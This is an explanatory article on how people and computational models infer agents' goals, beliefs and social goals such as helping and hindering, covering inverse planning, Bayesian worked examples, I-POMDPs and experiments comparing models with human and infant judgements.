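# Inferring social goals and beliefs about others' goals: how people and machines compare

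## How can a goal be inferred from what an agent does?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others and to explain their behaviour by them. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff named it in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have it. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. For example, when someone moves a colleague's book from a desk to a shelf, an onlooker may see the move as a kindness, a nuisance or mere tidying. That judgement involves both the mover's mind and the owner's. It builds on a simpler judgement about what one person wants and believes. Cognitive scientists have a fairly complete mathematical account, called inverse planning, of the simpler judgement.

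*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested that account with an animation of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve a campus with only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched the animation judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so they could not have reached this answer with a rule like "people want what they walk towards".

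An agent is anything that acts for a purpose, such as a person, a robot or a triangle in a cartoon. A goal is a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about, such as eating at the Mexican truck. A belief is what the agent takes the world to be like, and a false belief is one that does not match the world. The student's belief about the far spot was false, but it is needed to explain his walk.

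Psychologists have long used false-belief tasks to test whether a child has a theory of mind. In the best-known version, Sally leaves a marble in a box and goes out, Anne moves it to a basket, and the child is asked where Sally will look. Baker (2012) recounts in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* that three-year-olds overwhelmingly answer "the basket", where the marble really is, and that children begin to answer "the box" at about four or five. Experiments that measure how long infants look at a scene suggest some grasp of false belief as early as ten months, though other psychologists attribute these results to learned associations.

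### From goals to actions

To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer needs some idea of how goals produce behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the problem to vision. Vision recovers a scene from an image, reversing what computer graphics does. Similarly, an observer recovers goals and beliefs from actions by reversing planning. To do this, the observer assumes that agents are roughly rational, meaning that they choose actions that efficiently get them what they want, given what they believe. The account can describe how people interpret each other even if people aren't actually rational, because it only requires observers to expect rationality.

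A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe the situation of an agent who knows everything relevant about its surroundings. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, how each action changes the state, and the reward or cost of each action. In golf, for example, the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. The result of a shot depends partly on luck, and every stroke costs one. In the mazes of the 2009 study, the agent could move to any neighbouring square or stay put. Moves cost in proportion to distance, 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal one. Staying put also cost 1, which gave the agent a reason to keep going. The value of an action is the expected reward minus the expected cost, counting the action itself and everything the agent does afterwards. Under a good plan,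 the agent takes the action with the highest value in every state.

The student cannot see behind the building, so he does not know the full state of the world. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by giving the agent observations that reveal only part of the state, and a belief that assigns a probability to each possible state. After seeing the Korean truck in the near spot, the student might give 60% to the Mexican truck being in the far spot, 30% to the Lebanese truck and 10% to the spot being empty. Each observation raises the probability of the states that would have produced it and lowers the rest. If he looks round the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, the probability that it is there rises to 100%.

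The value of an action depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its desires. Suppose a student would walk up to 20 extra steps to have a Mexican lunch rather than a Korean one, and going round the building to look for the Mexican truck adds 8 steps whatever he finds. The detour is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of finding the truck is above 8/20, or 40%. If he craved Mexican food twice as much, he would need only a chance above 20%. A strong desire with a weak belief can therefore lead to the same detour as a weaker desire with a stronger belief, so an observer has to weigh the two together. Explaining the detour doesn't require a separate motive of curiosity, because he will go and look whenever the expected benefit outweighs the extra walking.

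Real agents dither and make mistakes, so the model does not have them always take the best action. It makes better actions more probable:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_g(b,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, V_g(b,a')\big)}$$

Here $V_g(b,a)$ is the value of action $a$ to an agent with goal $g$ and belief $b$, and the sum runs over all the actions $a'$ the agent could have taken. If the agent has full knowledge, $b$ is the true state. The exponential keeps the probabilities positive, since values are often negative. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* with the example of a man choosing a bar, where each bar's value is its quality minus its distance from work. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use the same rule but replace the value with the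 negative of the cost of the best remaining plan.

β (beta) sets how strongly the agent favors actions with higher value. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. At β = 1, an action that saves one step is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. At β = 2.5, the best-fitting figure for the main food-truck experiment, it is about 12 times as likely. At very high β, the agent almost never makes a mistake.

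### From actions back to goals

Bayes' rule does the reversing. For each goal the agent might have, the observer asks how probable the observed actions would be if that were the goal. This is the likelihood. Multiplying it by the prior, the probability of the goal before anything happened, and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of the goal now that the behaviour is in view. For two steps:

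$$P(g \mid a_1, a_2) \propto P(g)\, P(a_1 \mid g)\, P(a_2 \mid g, a_1)$$

In an invented example, a woman at a street corner is going either to a library three blocks east or to a bakery two blocks east and two blocks north. An observer has no idea which, so each goal starts with a probability of 0.5. Each block carries a penalty of 1, β is 1, and at each of the first two corners she can go east or north. She goes east, then north.

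If she wants the bakery, she has to walk four blocks whether she starts east or north, so each direction has probability 0.5. The same is true at the next corner. If she wants the library, the walk is three blocks if she starts east and five if she starts north, because she would have to come back down again. Under the rule, she goes east with probability $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+e^{-5})$, or 0.88, and north with probability 0.12. The difference is again two blocks at the second corner, so the probabilities are the same there.

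| Observed step | Likelihood if bakery | Likelihood if library | Posterior for bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| East | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| North | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

The step east fits both goals but fits the library better, so the probability of the bakery falls to 0.36. The step north is a poor way to reach the library, so the probability of the bakery rises to 0.70. The two steps together have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the goal is the bakery and 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.105 if it is the library. The result depends on β. An observer who expects a more careful walker, with β = 2, ends at 0.93, because such a walker would hardly ever take a wasteful turn. With β = 0.5, the observer ends at only 0.56. The result also depends on the prior. If the woman goes to the library three days out of four, the same two steps at β = 1 leave the bakery at only 0.44.

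The food-truck model does the same thing over more unknowns. Write $D$ for the student's desires, $B_0$ and $B_1$ for his beliefs before and after he looks, $P$ for what he sees, $S$ for the actual situation and $A$ for his action:

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

From right to left, the factors are the prior, what the student would see from where he stands, how seeing it would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. Applied to his walk, they rule out most explanations. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck. One who liked Lebanese best would have gone round the building but would not have turned back. One who liked Mexican best but was sure that truck had stayed away would have had no reason to look. The remaining explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and thought there was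 a fair chance of finding it. To infer desires alone, the observer adds up the probabilities over all the beliefs the student might have had. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) states this in a general form that covers any hidden mental variable. Inverse planning of this kind is still used for AI systems that interpret images and text together, and *Who Knows What* (2026) singles it out as useful when an action is rational under a false belief.

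### How closely the model matches people

In the maze experiments of 2009, participants watched a dot move among three marked goals and rated, whenever it paused, how likely each goal was. Baker reports the results as correlations between model and average human judgement, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model in which the dot keeps one fixed goal throughout reached 0.82, and one in which the goal occasionally changes reached 0.97. A crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards scored almost as well, at 0.96. Its predictions differed from those of the changing-goal model mainly where the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In those cases people used the whole path, as inverse planning does.

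Two further experiments separated the models more sharply. When participants judged what the goal had been at an earlier point on the path, the changing-goal model scored 0.95 and the fixed-goal model 0.57. When they predicted a new route from earlier ones, a model that allowed stops on the way to a final goal scored best (0.96), and the changing-goal model scored only 0.54. So the inversion works well, but the researchers chose which sorts of goal to consider, and the right choice differed from task to task. The best value of β for the changing-goal model also fell from 2.0 to 0.5 between the first two experiments, even though both used the same set of paths. β seems to measure the observers' uncertainty as much as the agent's carelessness.

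The food-truck study is the stronger test because it includes judgments about beliefs. In one experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In another, 176 people saw only an agent's path and had to infer where three hidden food carts were. Baker and colleagues also tested a rule based on motion alone and versions of the model with a part removed.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
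|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the true state of the world | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

When the model leaves out false beliefs or the effort of walking, it predicts people's belief judgements very poorly and their desire judgements less well, which is good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires jointly. The motion rule complicates this conclusion because it matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did. However, it needed five weights fitted to those ratings and another five fitted to the desire ratings. For the hidden carts, it needed 48 new weights and still did badly, whereas the full model carried over from one task to the other.

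Averaged over the seven broad types of scenario, the full model's figures rise to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. For desires, nearly all the agreement is at that coarse level, and within a type the model's predictions had almost no relation to what people said. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no combination of belief and desire would make the path rational. People can still form an opinion about someone who takes such a path, but a model built on rational planning can infer little from it.

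### Other people as part of the surroundings

All of this concerns a single-agent model, which contains one agent's goal and its beliefs about the physical world, but no other minds. Other people can appear in it only as things with a position. The scheme that Baker and colleagues formalised in 2009 puts "other agents" in the environment alongside objects and obstacles. This can explain why a man crossing a station swerves round a stranger, but not why he stops to hold a door for her, which takes time and gets him nothing he wanted for himself. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) dealt with such cases by treating helping and hindering as goals in their own right, in a world with more than one planner.

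In the example of the colleague's book, the model can assign the mover the goal "book on the shelf", which fits every movement of the arm. But the model represents neither the owner's wishes nor the mover's beliefs about them, so it assigns the same goal whether the mover is doing a favour, acting out of spite or just tidying.

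## What more must be inferred when one agent's goal depends on another's?

A social goal is one that depends on another agent's goal, such as helping or hindering that agent. For example, a woman might move a book to help a colleague find it or to keep him from finding it. An observer who sees her move it has to infer things about her that a single-agent model leaves out. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests people and AI systems on three unknowns: her belief about the physical world (where the book is, what is in the cupboard), her social goal (to help, to hinder, or to act without regard to his goal), and her belief about his goal (what she thinks he wants). Either belief may be false. The observer may not know the colleague's real goal either, but that goal affects what she sets out to do only through her belief about it.

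Shi and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts away a book on Bob's desk. She may be tidying up for him or hiding the book from him. If the observer had earlier heard Bob ask Alice where the book was, hiding would be much more likely. The observer would learn from Bob's question that Alice knows he is looking for the book, though not whether she is kind. If she knows this and still puts the book away, she is probably not trying to help.

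### Failed help and accidental help

Whether an act leaves another person better off is not always a good guide to the agent's social goal, because an act based on a false belief can have the opposite result to the one intended. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, give two examples of well-meant acts that go wrong. In a short story, a husband sells his watch to buy combs for his wife, who can no longer use them because she has secretly sold her hair. In the other example, a child puts a classmate's bag in the recycling, unaware that there is a cupcake inside.

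The reverse happens too. In another example from Shi and colleagues, John asks Mary where the beer is, she suggests the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have known where the beer was and wanted to help. She may also have wanted to mislead him, and picked the coffee table because she wrongly believed that the beer was somewhere else. If that other place is the fridge, the possibilities look like this:

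| Mary believes the beer is | She wants to help | She wants to hinder |
|---|---|---|
| On the coffee table (true) | She names the coffee table, and John finds the beer | She names another place, and John searches in vain |
| In the fridge (false) | She names the fridge, and John searches in vain | She names a place other than the fridge, perhaps the coffee table, where John finds the beer |

Mary may have been helping or hindering John whether or not he finds the beer. An observer could work out her social goal or her belief about the beer from what she said, but only if they already knew the other.

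Toddlers may already consider what a helper knows. Woo and Spelke showed 15-month-olds a puppet show in which a bear repeatedly chose one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits watched. The bear left, and a pair of hands swapped the toys. When the bear came back, each rabbit opened a different box. If the rabbits had seen the swap, the toddlers preferred the one that opened the box with the bear's toy in it. If the rabbits had been away during the swap, the toddlers preferred the one that opened the box where it had last seen the toy, even though the other rabbit had found the toy by luck. The result held across three experiments with 118 toddlers, but it deserves some caution because other laboratories have often failed to replicate evidence that children this young track false beliefs. Woo and Spelke argue that those studies often failed because most showed a stranger looking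 for an object, and toddlers follow beliefs better when an action affects somebody else.

The rabbits were mistaken about the physical world, whereas an earlier experiment that Woo and Spelke describe varied what the helper knew about the other's goal. Ten-month-olds saw one puppet give another its favourite toy. They reached for the giver only if the giver had been there when the other puppet showed which toy it preferred. A giver who had not been there could have chosen the right toy only by chance.

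Outside the laboratory, a helper usually has to infer the other person's goal, and this takes time. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, had 80 pairs of people play a game with coloured blocks on a grid. One player had a secret goal from a list of 48, such as moving all the blue blocks to a certain room. The other was there to help, and could move a block or pass. Helpers passed on over 40% of first turns and about a quarter of all turns. Kumar and Steyvers interpret the early passes as helpers waiting for more evidence about the goal. Someone who saw only the first turn could easily mistake a waiting helper for a person with no interest in helping.

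### A stake in someone else's reward

To use inverse planning on social goals, an observer needs to say what a helper or a hinderer would do in any given situation. A list of helpful movements would never be complete. Ullman and colleagues instead define the two goals by what the agent gets out of them. Call the social agent $j$ and the other agent $i$. In state $S$, if $j$ takes action $A_j$, her reward is

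$$R_j(S, A_j) = \rho\, \mathbb{E}_{A_i}\big[R_i(S, A_i)\big] - c(S, A_j)$$

$R_i$ is the other agent's reward, meaning what he gains from the state minus the cost of his own action. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the actions he might take, weighted by their probability, and $c$ is the cost of her own action. ρ (rho) is positive if she is helping and negative if she is hindering, and its size measures how much she cares about his reward relative to her own effort.

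In their model, an agent has either a social goal or a goal of its own, such as reaching a flower. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) restates the rule by giving a robot a social bonus equal to ρ times another character's reward. When ρ = 0, the agent is neutral and acts independently.

Suppose a boulder blocks a corridor, so the other agent must walk six extra squares to get round it. The social agent can clear the corridor in two moves, and each move by either agent lowers that agent's reward by 1. Leaving aside the small penalty for standing still, clearing the corridor is worthwhile for her if 6ρ is greater than 2, so any ρ above one third is enough. Now suppose the corridor is open and she could block it in two moves. If ρ = −1, his loss of 6 is worth 6 to her, which outweighs the 2 she loses by moving. An observer can use the same calculation to infer ρ from her actions. If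 she goes to great trouble to save him a few steps, she must care about him a good deal. If she does nothing, she may still care a little but find the trouble too great.

This definition covers acts that look very different. In the mazes that Ullman and colleagues used to compare the model with human judges, a large agent might push a small one towards its goal, move a boulder out of its path or step aside. Pushing involves contact, the boulder may be some distance from the small agent, and stepping aside can take the large agent further away. All three count as helping because they raise the small agent's expected reward. Under this definition, the same movement can also rightly count as helping or hindering, depending on the small agent's goal. A push to the left helps an agent who wants the flower on the left and hinders one who wants the tree on the right.

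Because $R_i$ includes the other agent's costs, making a task easier for him is helpful even if he would have managed alone. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, tested whether children share this idea of help. They call helping a second-order goal, since the helper's reward contains the reward of the person she helps. They contrast it with giving, where the goal is just to hand something over. Sixty-four three-year-olds watched a character who wanted an apple and two others who each moved a rock. One of the two opened a shorter path to the apple. Asked who had helped, the children chose that character 61% of the time when the other rock was irrelevant, and 64% of the time when the other character had blocked a path. Chance was 50%, so these results give modest support to the idea that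 children understand help this way.

When the same children had to help by choosing a rock to move, they did not reliably pick the one that opened the shorter path. This is consistent with the definition, because the character could not reach an apple until one of the rocks moved, so either choice left it better off. The results from 12-month-olds are harder to reconcile with an early grasp of the idea. Infants who had seen a helper clear a path looked about as long when the helper later moved an obstacle that was in nobody's way as when it cleared the path again. They had understood the goal of the character who wanted the object, because they expected it to take the direct route.

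Ullman and colleagues admit a gap in their definition. Their helper acts only if there is some chance that the other agent will get a worthwhile reward, yet people often help with things they think are very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a man has lost a ring worth 50 to him on a beach. Searching for an hour lowers a friend's own utility by 1 and raises the chance of finding the ring by one percentage point. The expected benefit to the man is 0.5, so the friend should help only if ρ is above 2, which means caring about the man's interests more than twice as much as about the friend's own time. Most people who spend an hour helping a friend search do not care that much.

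Ullman and colleagues suggest, but leave for later work, that the helper's reward might also depend on the other agent's value function, which is the total reward he can expect from his current state. This helper would gain as soon as the other agent was better placed, and keep gaining while he stayed better placed, even if he never reached his goal. This might not be enough to explain the ring example, since the man's prospects hardly improve and part of what he values may be the company.

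Another limitation of the 2009 model matters more for the book on the desk. Its agents know the layout of the world, and the social agent plans with the other agent's actual goal, so the model cannot represent the man who bought the combs. To represent him, it has to replace the other agent's reward with the reward the helper *believes* that agent would get, and it has to let the helper be wrong about the world as well. The helper then needs a model of the other agent that the helper can revise.

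### One mind inside another

An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has no good place for a model of another agent. The agent's beliefs are about the physical state, so other people's actions have to be treated as a kind of random disturbance in how that state changes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which the state also includes a model of the other agent, which can cover his beliefs, his preferences, what he can do and what he can perceive. The agent cannot directly observe or change the other's beliefs and preferences. She can only infer them from their effects, and change his beliefs by changing what he observes.

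His mind may in turn contain a model of hers, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the minds up in levels:

- At level 0, an agent has beliefs about the physical state only. Other agents are noise.
- At level 1, she has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent.
- At level 2, her beliefs also cover level-1 models of him, in which he has beliefs about her.

Suppose David knows where his book is and where he wants it, and doesn't think about anyone else. He is at level 0. Sarah, who has beliefs about what David wants and knows, is at level 1. If David starts locking the book in a drawer because he expects Sarah to misread what he wants and move the book, he is at level 2. Shi and colleagues write the level-1 state as $(s, b_j, g_j)$: the state of the world, the other agent's belief about it, and that agent's goal. Sarah's belief about the world and her belief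 about David's goal are two of the three unknowns about her, and both are included in her probabilities over this state. The third is her social goal, which determines how she acts on those beliefs.

At level 1, an agent uses each observation to update its beliefs about both the world and the other agent, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show with a two-player game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Both players act at the same time, and each can open a door or listen for a growl. A player loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for opening the prize's door, and loses 1 for listening. The growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Neither player's payoff depends directly on what the other does, but whenever either opens a door, the tiger's position is randomized again, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. Doors creak when they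 open, and a player hears the creaks with 90% accuracy.

Suppose Ann has no idea where the tiger is and knows that Ben doesn't either. Someone that uncertain does best to listen, so she predicts that he will. She listens too, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Her probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. She also revises her view of Ben. He must have heard a growl too, so his probability that the tiger is on the left is now either 0.85 or 0.15. They were listening to the same tiger, so he probably heard what she heard. The probability that his estimate is 0.85 is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.75.

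A level-0 player would assume that Ben opens each door 10% of the time and listens 80% of the time, whatever has happened so far. In a three-round version where Ann starts with no idea what Ben believes, she puts his chance of listening next at 97% after hearing just one growl and no creak. This better forecast raises her expected score. It makes no difference when there is only one round, because she has no chance to use what she learns about him.

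Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expected an agent's preferences to usually concern the physical state, as in the tiger problem. But their framework also lets the reward depend on the agent's model of the other agent. Helping and hindering require this, because a helper's reward changes with what she thinks the other agent wants.

These calculations take exponentially more work as the level rises. If a planner considers $M$ possible models of the other agent at each level, solving a problem at level $l$ takes about as much work as solving $M^l$ ordinary problems, each of which is already hard. With ten models, that means 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. With no limit on the levels, no computer could find the exact answer. A perfect model of the other agent would have to include that agent's model of the modeller, which leads to the kind of self-reference behind Gödel's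 incompleteness theorem. Limiting the levels makes the problem manageable, but an agent who stops at one level may fail to predict someone who reasons at the next.

Most researchers accept that drawback and stop at one or two levels. Ullman and colleagues use social agents that model the other agent's planning and simple agents that expect others to move more or less at random. Shi and colleagues propose a method that uses levels 0 and 1. It relies on the record of what both people have said and done instead of calculating what one thinks the other believes.

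Deeper reasoning has also made little difference in some simple tasks. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008), Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum modelled how people judge whether one moving dot is approaching or avoiding another. They compared agents who expect the other dot to wander at random (level 0 in the scheme above) with agents who predict its moves from its goal (level 1). The two versions made similar predictions, and both accounted for people's judgements. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the more complicated version, though Baker and colleagues called for experiments that would separate the two.

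People can reason at deeper levels when it helps. In Kumar and Steyvers's block game, players with the secret goal tended to start with moves that helped reveal it. If the goal was to get all the blue blocks into room C, moving a blue block there fit six of the possible goals. Moving a green block that lay on top of a blue one was just as useful but fit twelve. Players' useful first moves ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random. A player who chooses a move for what the helper will infer from it is reasoning at level 2, because she is thinking about how the helper reasons about her mind. Even so, Kumar and Steyvers kept their own models to shallow levels.

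### Sarah, David and the book

The dot study also supplies the formula for inferring goals and beliefs about goals together. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for two agents' goals, $B_1(G_2)$ for what the first thinks the second wants, $B_2(G_1)$ for the reverse, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for their actions and $W$ for the state of the world, which both agents know. Then

$$P(G_1, G_2, B_1(G_2), B_2(G_1) \mid A_1, A_2, W) \propto P(A_1 \mid G_1, B_1(G_2), W)\, P(A_2 \mid G_2, B_2(G_1), W)\, P(G_1, B_1(G_2))\, P(G_2, B_2(G_1))$$

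This is Bayes' rule again. The first two factors are the likelihoods of each agent's actions, given its goal and its belief about the other's goal. The last two are the priors. Each prior covers a goal and a belief *together*, so an observer can account for links between them. For example, people who mean to hinder someone usually know what that person wants. If the agents may be mistaken about the world, the observer must also infer their beliefs about $W$.

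In one of the questions that Shi and colleagues ask, David puts a book on the desk, and Sarah then moves it to the coffee table. Sarah can see where the book is, so her belief about the physical world is not in doubt. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that she would move the book with probability 0.8 if she wants to help and thinks David wants it on the coffee table, or if she wants to hinder and thinks he wants it on the desk. In the other two cases, moving the book would defeat her purpose, and the probability is 0.05. The table gives the posterior for each combination of goal and belief, first with equal priors throughout and then with a prior of 0.9 that she thinks he wants the book on the desk.

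| Sarah wants to | She thinks David wants the book on | Likelihood of the move | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, 0.9 prior for "desk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | The table | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Hinder | The desk | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Help | The desk | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Hinder | The table | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With equal priors, Sarah's move raises the total probability of the two goal-belief combinations in which her action serves her purpose from 50% to 94%. An observer who considered her goal and belief separately would miss this change, because helping and hindering each stay at 0.5, as do the two beliefs about what David wants. An observer who considers them together learns which goal probably goes with which belief, but not which goal or belief Sarah has.

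That knowledge becomes useful once the observer learns one of the two. If Sarah is helping, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability that she thinks David wants the table is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 0.94. If she is hindering, the same calculation gives 0.94 for the desk. This is why Shi and colleagues either state the other unknowns in their questions or pair them in the answers.

A prior can do the same, though less completely. David has just put the book on the desk, so an observer might give a probability of 0.9 to Sarah's thinking that he wants it there. The probability that she is hindering him then rises to 0.85, even though the observer started with no opinion about whether she is kind. If the observer also knows her to be kind, and gives helping a prior of 0.9 as well, the probability of helping ends at 0.61. A well-meant mistake and deliberate mischief are then equally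 probable, at 0.39 each. Almost all of the remaining 0.22 goes to a Sarah who is kind, knows what David wants and moved the book anyway. Such a person is unlikely to move the book, but the priors make her likely to be such a person. When an act that makes no sense gets that much probability, the observer has reason to look for another explanation.

Sarah may be acting independently, perhaps because she wants to read the book on the sofa. If she would then move it with probability 0.3, whatever she thought David wanted, and the three social goals have equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 0.37 each for helping and hindering and 0.26 for acting independently. The move still doesn't distinguish helping from hindering, because it fits both equally well if Sarah has the right belief about what David wants.

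Earlier behaviour can often reveal an agent's goal when its current behaviour is ambiguous. *PHASE* (2021) describes a later inverse-planning model that infers two agents' physical goals together with weights for how much each cares about the other. It notes that once a hinderer and its victim are in contact, it is often hard to tell which goal the victim was pursuing. The victim's movements at the start of the scene, when it could still move freely, may reveal that goal. Similarly, if David had walked past an empty coffee table to put his book on the desk, an observer could be fairly sure that he wanted it on the desk. To draw a conclusion about Sarah from this, the observer would also need to know whether she was in the room at the time.

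## Do people see helping and hindering in movement, or reason it out?

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a box with a door. Viewers saw characters who chased, hid and stole. The shapes had no faces or voices, so viewers' beliefs about the shapes' purposes came entirely from their movement and surroundings. Eighty years later, researchers still disagree about how people get from movement to purpose.

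On one account, people recognise social goals by sight. Chasing, fleeing and helping each have a typical pattern of motion, which people detect from cues such as direction, speed and distance. Blythe, Todd and Miller built a model of this kind in 1999. This account would explain why the impression comes so quickly, and why infants might have it too. On the other account, people infer social goals by inverse planning, which considers the walls and the other agent as well as the motion. This would explain why people can recognise help in a form they have never seen before, but it seems to require a lot of computation for such a quick judgement.

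Ullman and colleagues contrast the two accounts using the example of a triangle pushing a circle up a hill. An infant might see the push as help simply because the circle is now moving the same way it last moved by itself. Or the infant might think that the triangle knows what the circle wants, wants it to succeed, and has chosen a sensible way to help.

### The same steps between different walls

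The two accounts predict different judgements when the movement stays the same and the surroundings change. Baker and colleagues tested this in their 2008 study of approaching and avoiding, which are simpler social goals than helping. Twenty people from MIT watched a red and a green dot take a few steps on a grid with a wall across it. They were told that the dots were aliens that knew the whole layout but could pass only through gaps in the wall. Participants then chose "approaching", "avoiding" or "can't tell" for each dot. The dots moved towards each other, away from each other, or both in the same direction. Each pattern appeared in seven settings, and in three of the seven the dots took exactly the same steps while the gap was in a different place.

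The position of the gap changed people's answers. When the red dot moved towards the green one and left an open gap behind it, people were confident that it was approaching. Without a gap behind it, they were unsure, because a dot that wanted to escape might also have had to move that way. Bayes' rule gives the same pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that a red dot that wants to approach takes these steps with probability 0.8. If there is a gap behind it, a red dot that wants to escape takes them with probability only 0.05, and equal priors give a posterior of 0.94 for approaching. If the only gap is past the green dot, the escaping dot might take the same steps with probability 0.6, which lowers the posterior for approaching to 0.57.

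Baker and colleagues also tried two models based on motion cues. One treated any step that brought the dots closer as a sign of approach. The other did the same but took some account of the surroundings by measuring distance along the open route round the wall. Neither could represent a dot that moves closer now in order to get away later, and their predictions for a given pattern of movement were the same in every setting. A defender of the visual account could fix this experiment by adding a cue such as "there is an exit behind it", but the next layout might need yet another cue.

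### Twenty-four scenes in a maze

Helping should be harder to recognise by sight than approaching, since it can take many forms. Ullman and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 20 adults and 24 animated scenes. In each scene, a small agent wanted to reach either a flower or a tree. A large agent either wanted one of these objects for itself or wanted to help or hinder the small agent. The large agent could push the small one and, in half the scenes, a boulder. The small agent's moves failed about 40% of the time.

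Each scene lasted 16 frames. Participants judged it at four points, three of them partway through, which made 96 clips in all. The researchers chose stopping points before and after revealing moves. At each point, participants picked the large agent's goal from the four possibilities and rated their confidence. The researchers then averaged the answers, giving more weight to confident ones.

The inverse-planning model gave the four goals equal priors and assumed that a helper gains when the other agent gains. Its rival used ten visual cues:

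- how far the large agent had just moved, and whether that was more or less than on the step before
- its distance from the flower and from the tree, and how each was changing
- its distance from the small agent, and how that was changing
- the small agent's distance from the flower and from the tree

The researchers fitted the weights on these cues to the participants' own answers, which gave the visual model a considerable advantage. They also helped the inverse-planning model somewhat by averaging it over a range of reward settings that fitted the clips well. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

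| Judgement | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Social goal or object goal | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Which social goal: helping or hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The overall figures are close. The visual model was better at recognising that the large agent wanted an object, and just as good at recognising that the agent had some social goal, probably because an agent that moves away from both objects is unlikely to want either. But it was poor at telling helping from hindering. In many clips where participants were sure of one or the other, it rated the two about equally likely.

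In one scene, for example, the large agent wanders over both objects, so at first it might want either. Then it takes one step and blocks the small agent's way. Participants and the inverse-planning model both treated that step as strong evidence of hindering. The visual model also favored hindering, but with much less confidence, and eight frames later it was still uncertain whether the large agent was hindering or helping.

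The visual model also transferred poorly. When the researchers fitted it to the scenes without a boulder and tested it on the scenes with one, its correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it was 0.36. The weights evidently captured what helping looked like in one set of scenes, and the boulder changed what it looked like.

Inverse planning matched people's judgements best at the end of the scene. The correlation was then 0.97, and the model's most likely goal was the same as people's in 23 of the 24 scenes. In the other scene, hindering and wanting the flower were rated almost equally likely by both the model and people.

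People and the model sometimes disagreed earlier in the scenes, and one of these cases favours the visual account. The small agent is trying to enter the room with the flower. The large agent comes up from below, pushes it one step towards the flower and goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent was so close to its goal that a helper could have saved effort by staying put. Perhaps people responded directly to the sight of one agent pushing another the way it wanted to go. Or perhaps they do reason about goals, but don't expect a helper to be so careful about the effort of one extra step. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

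It also tested only one visual model, and a fairly limited one, since a visual system could surely take in more than the model's ten cues. All ten describe the latest moves, and none indicates whether the agents are touching each other or the boulder.

### A visual model that represents relations

There is evidence that people see helping and hindering in movement. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, list several signs that the visual system itself picks out social interactions. People find interacting pairs faster than other pairs in a crowded display. When each eye sees a different picture, a picture of an interaction tends to reach awareness first. Interactions, like faces, are harder to recognise upside down. Brain imaging also shows responses to interactions in visual areas, separate from the areas that people use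 to think about what others believe. Malik and Isik suggest that the visual system represents relations, such as who is touching what. These findings don't mean that people rely on crude cues like speed.

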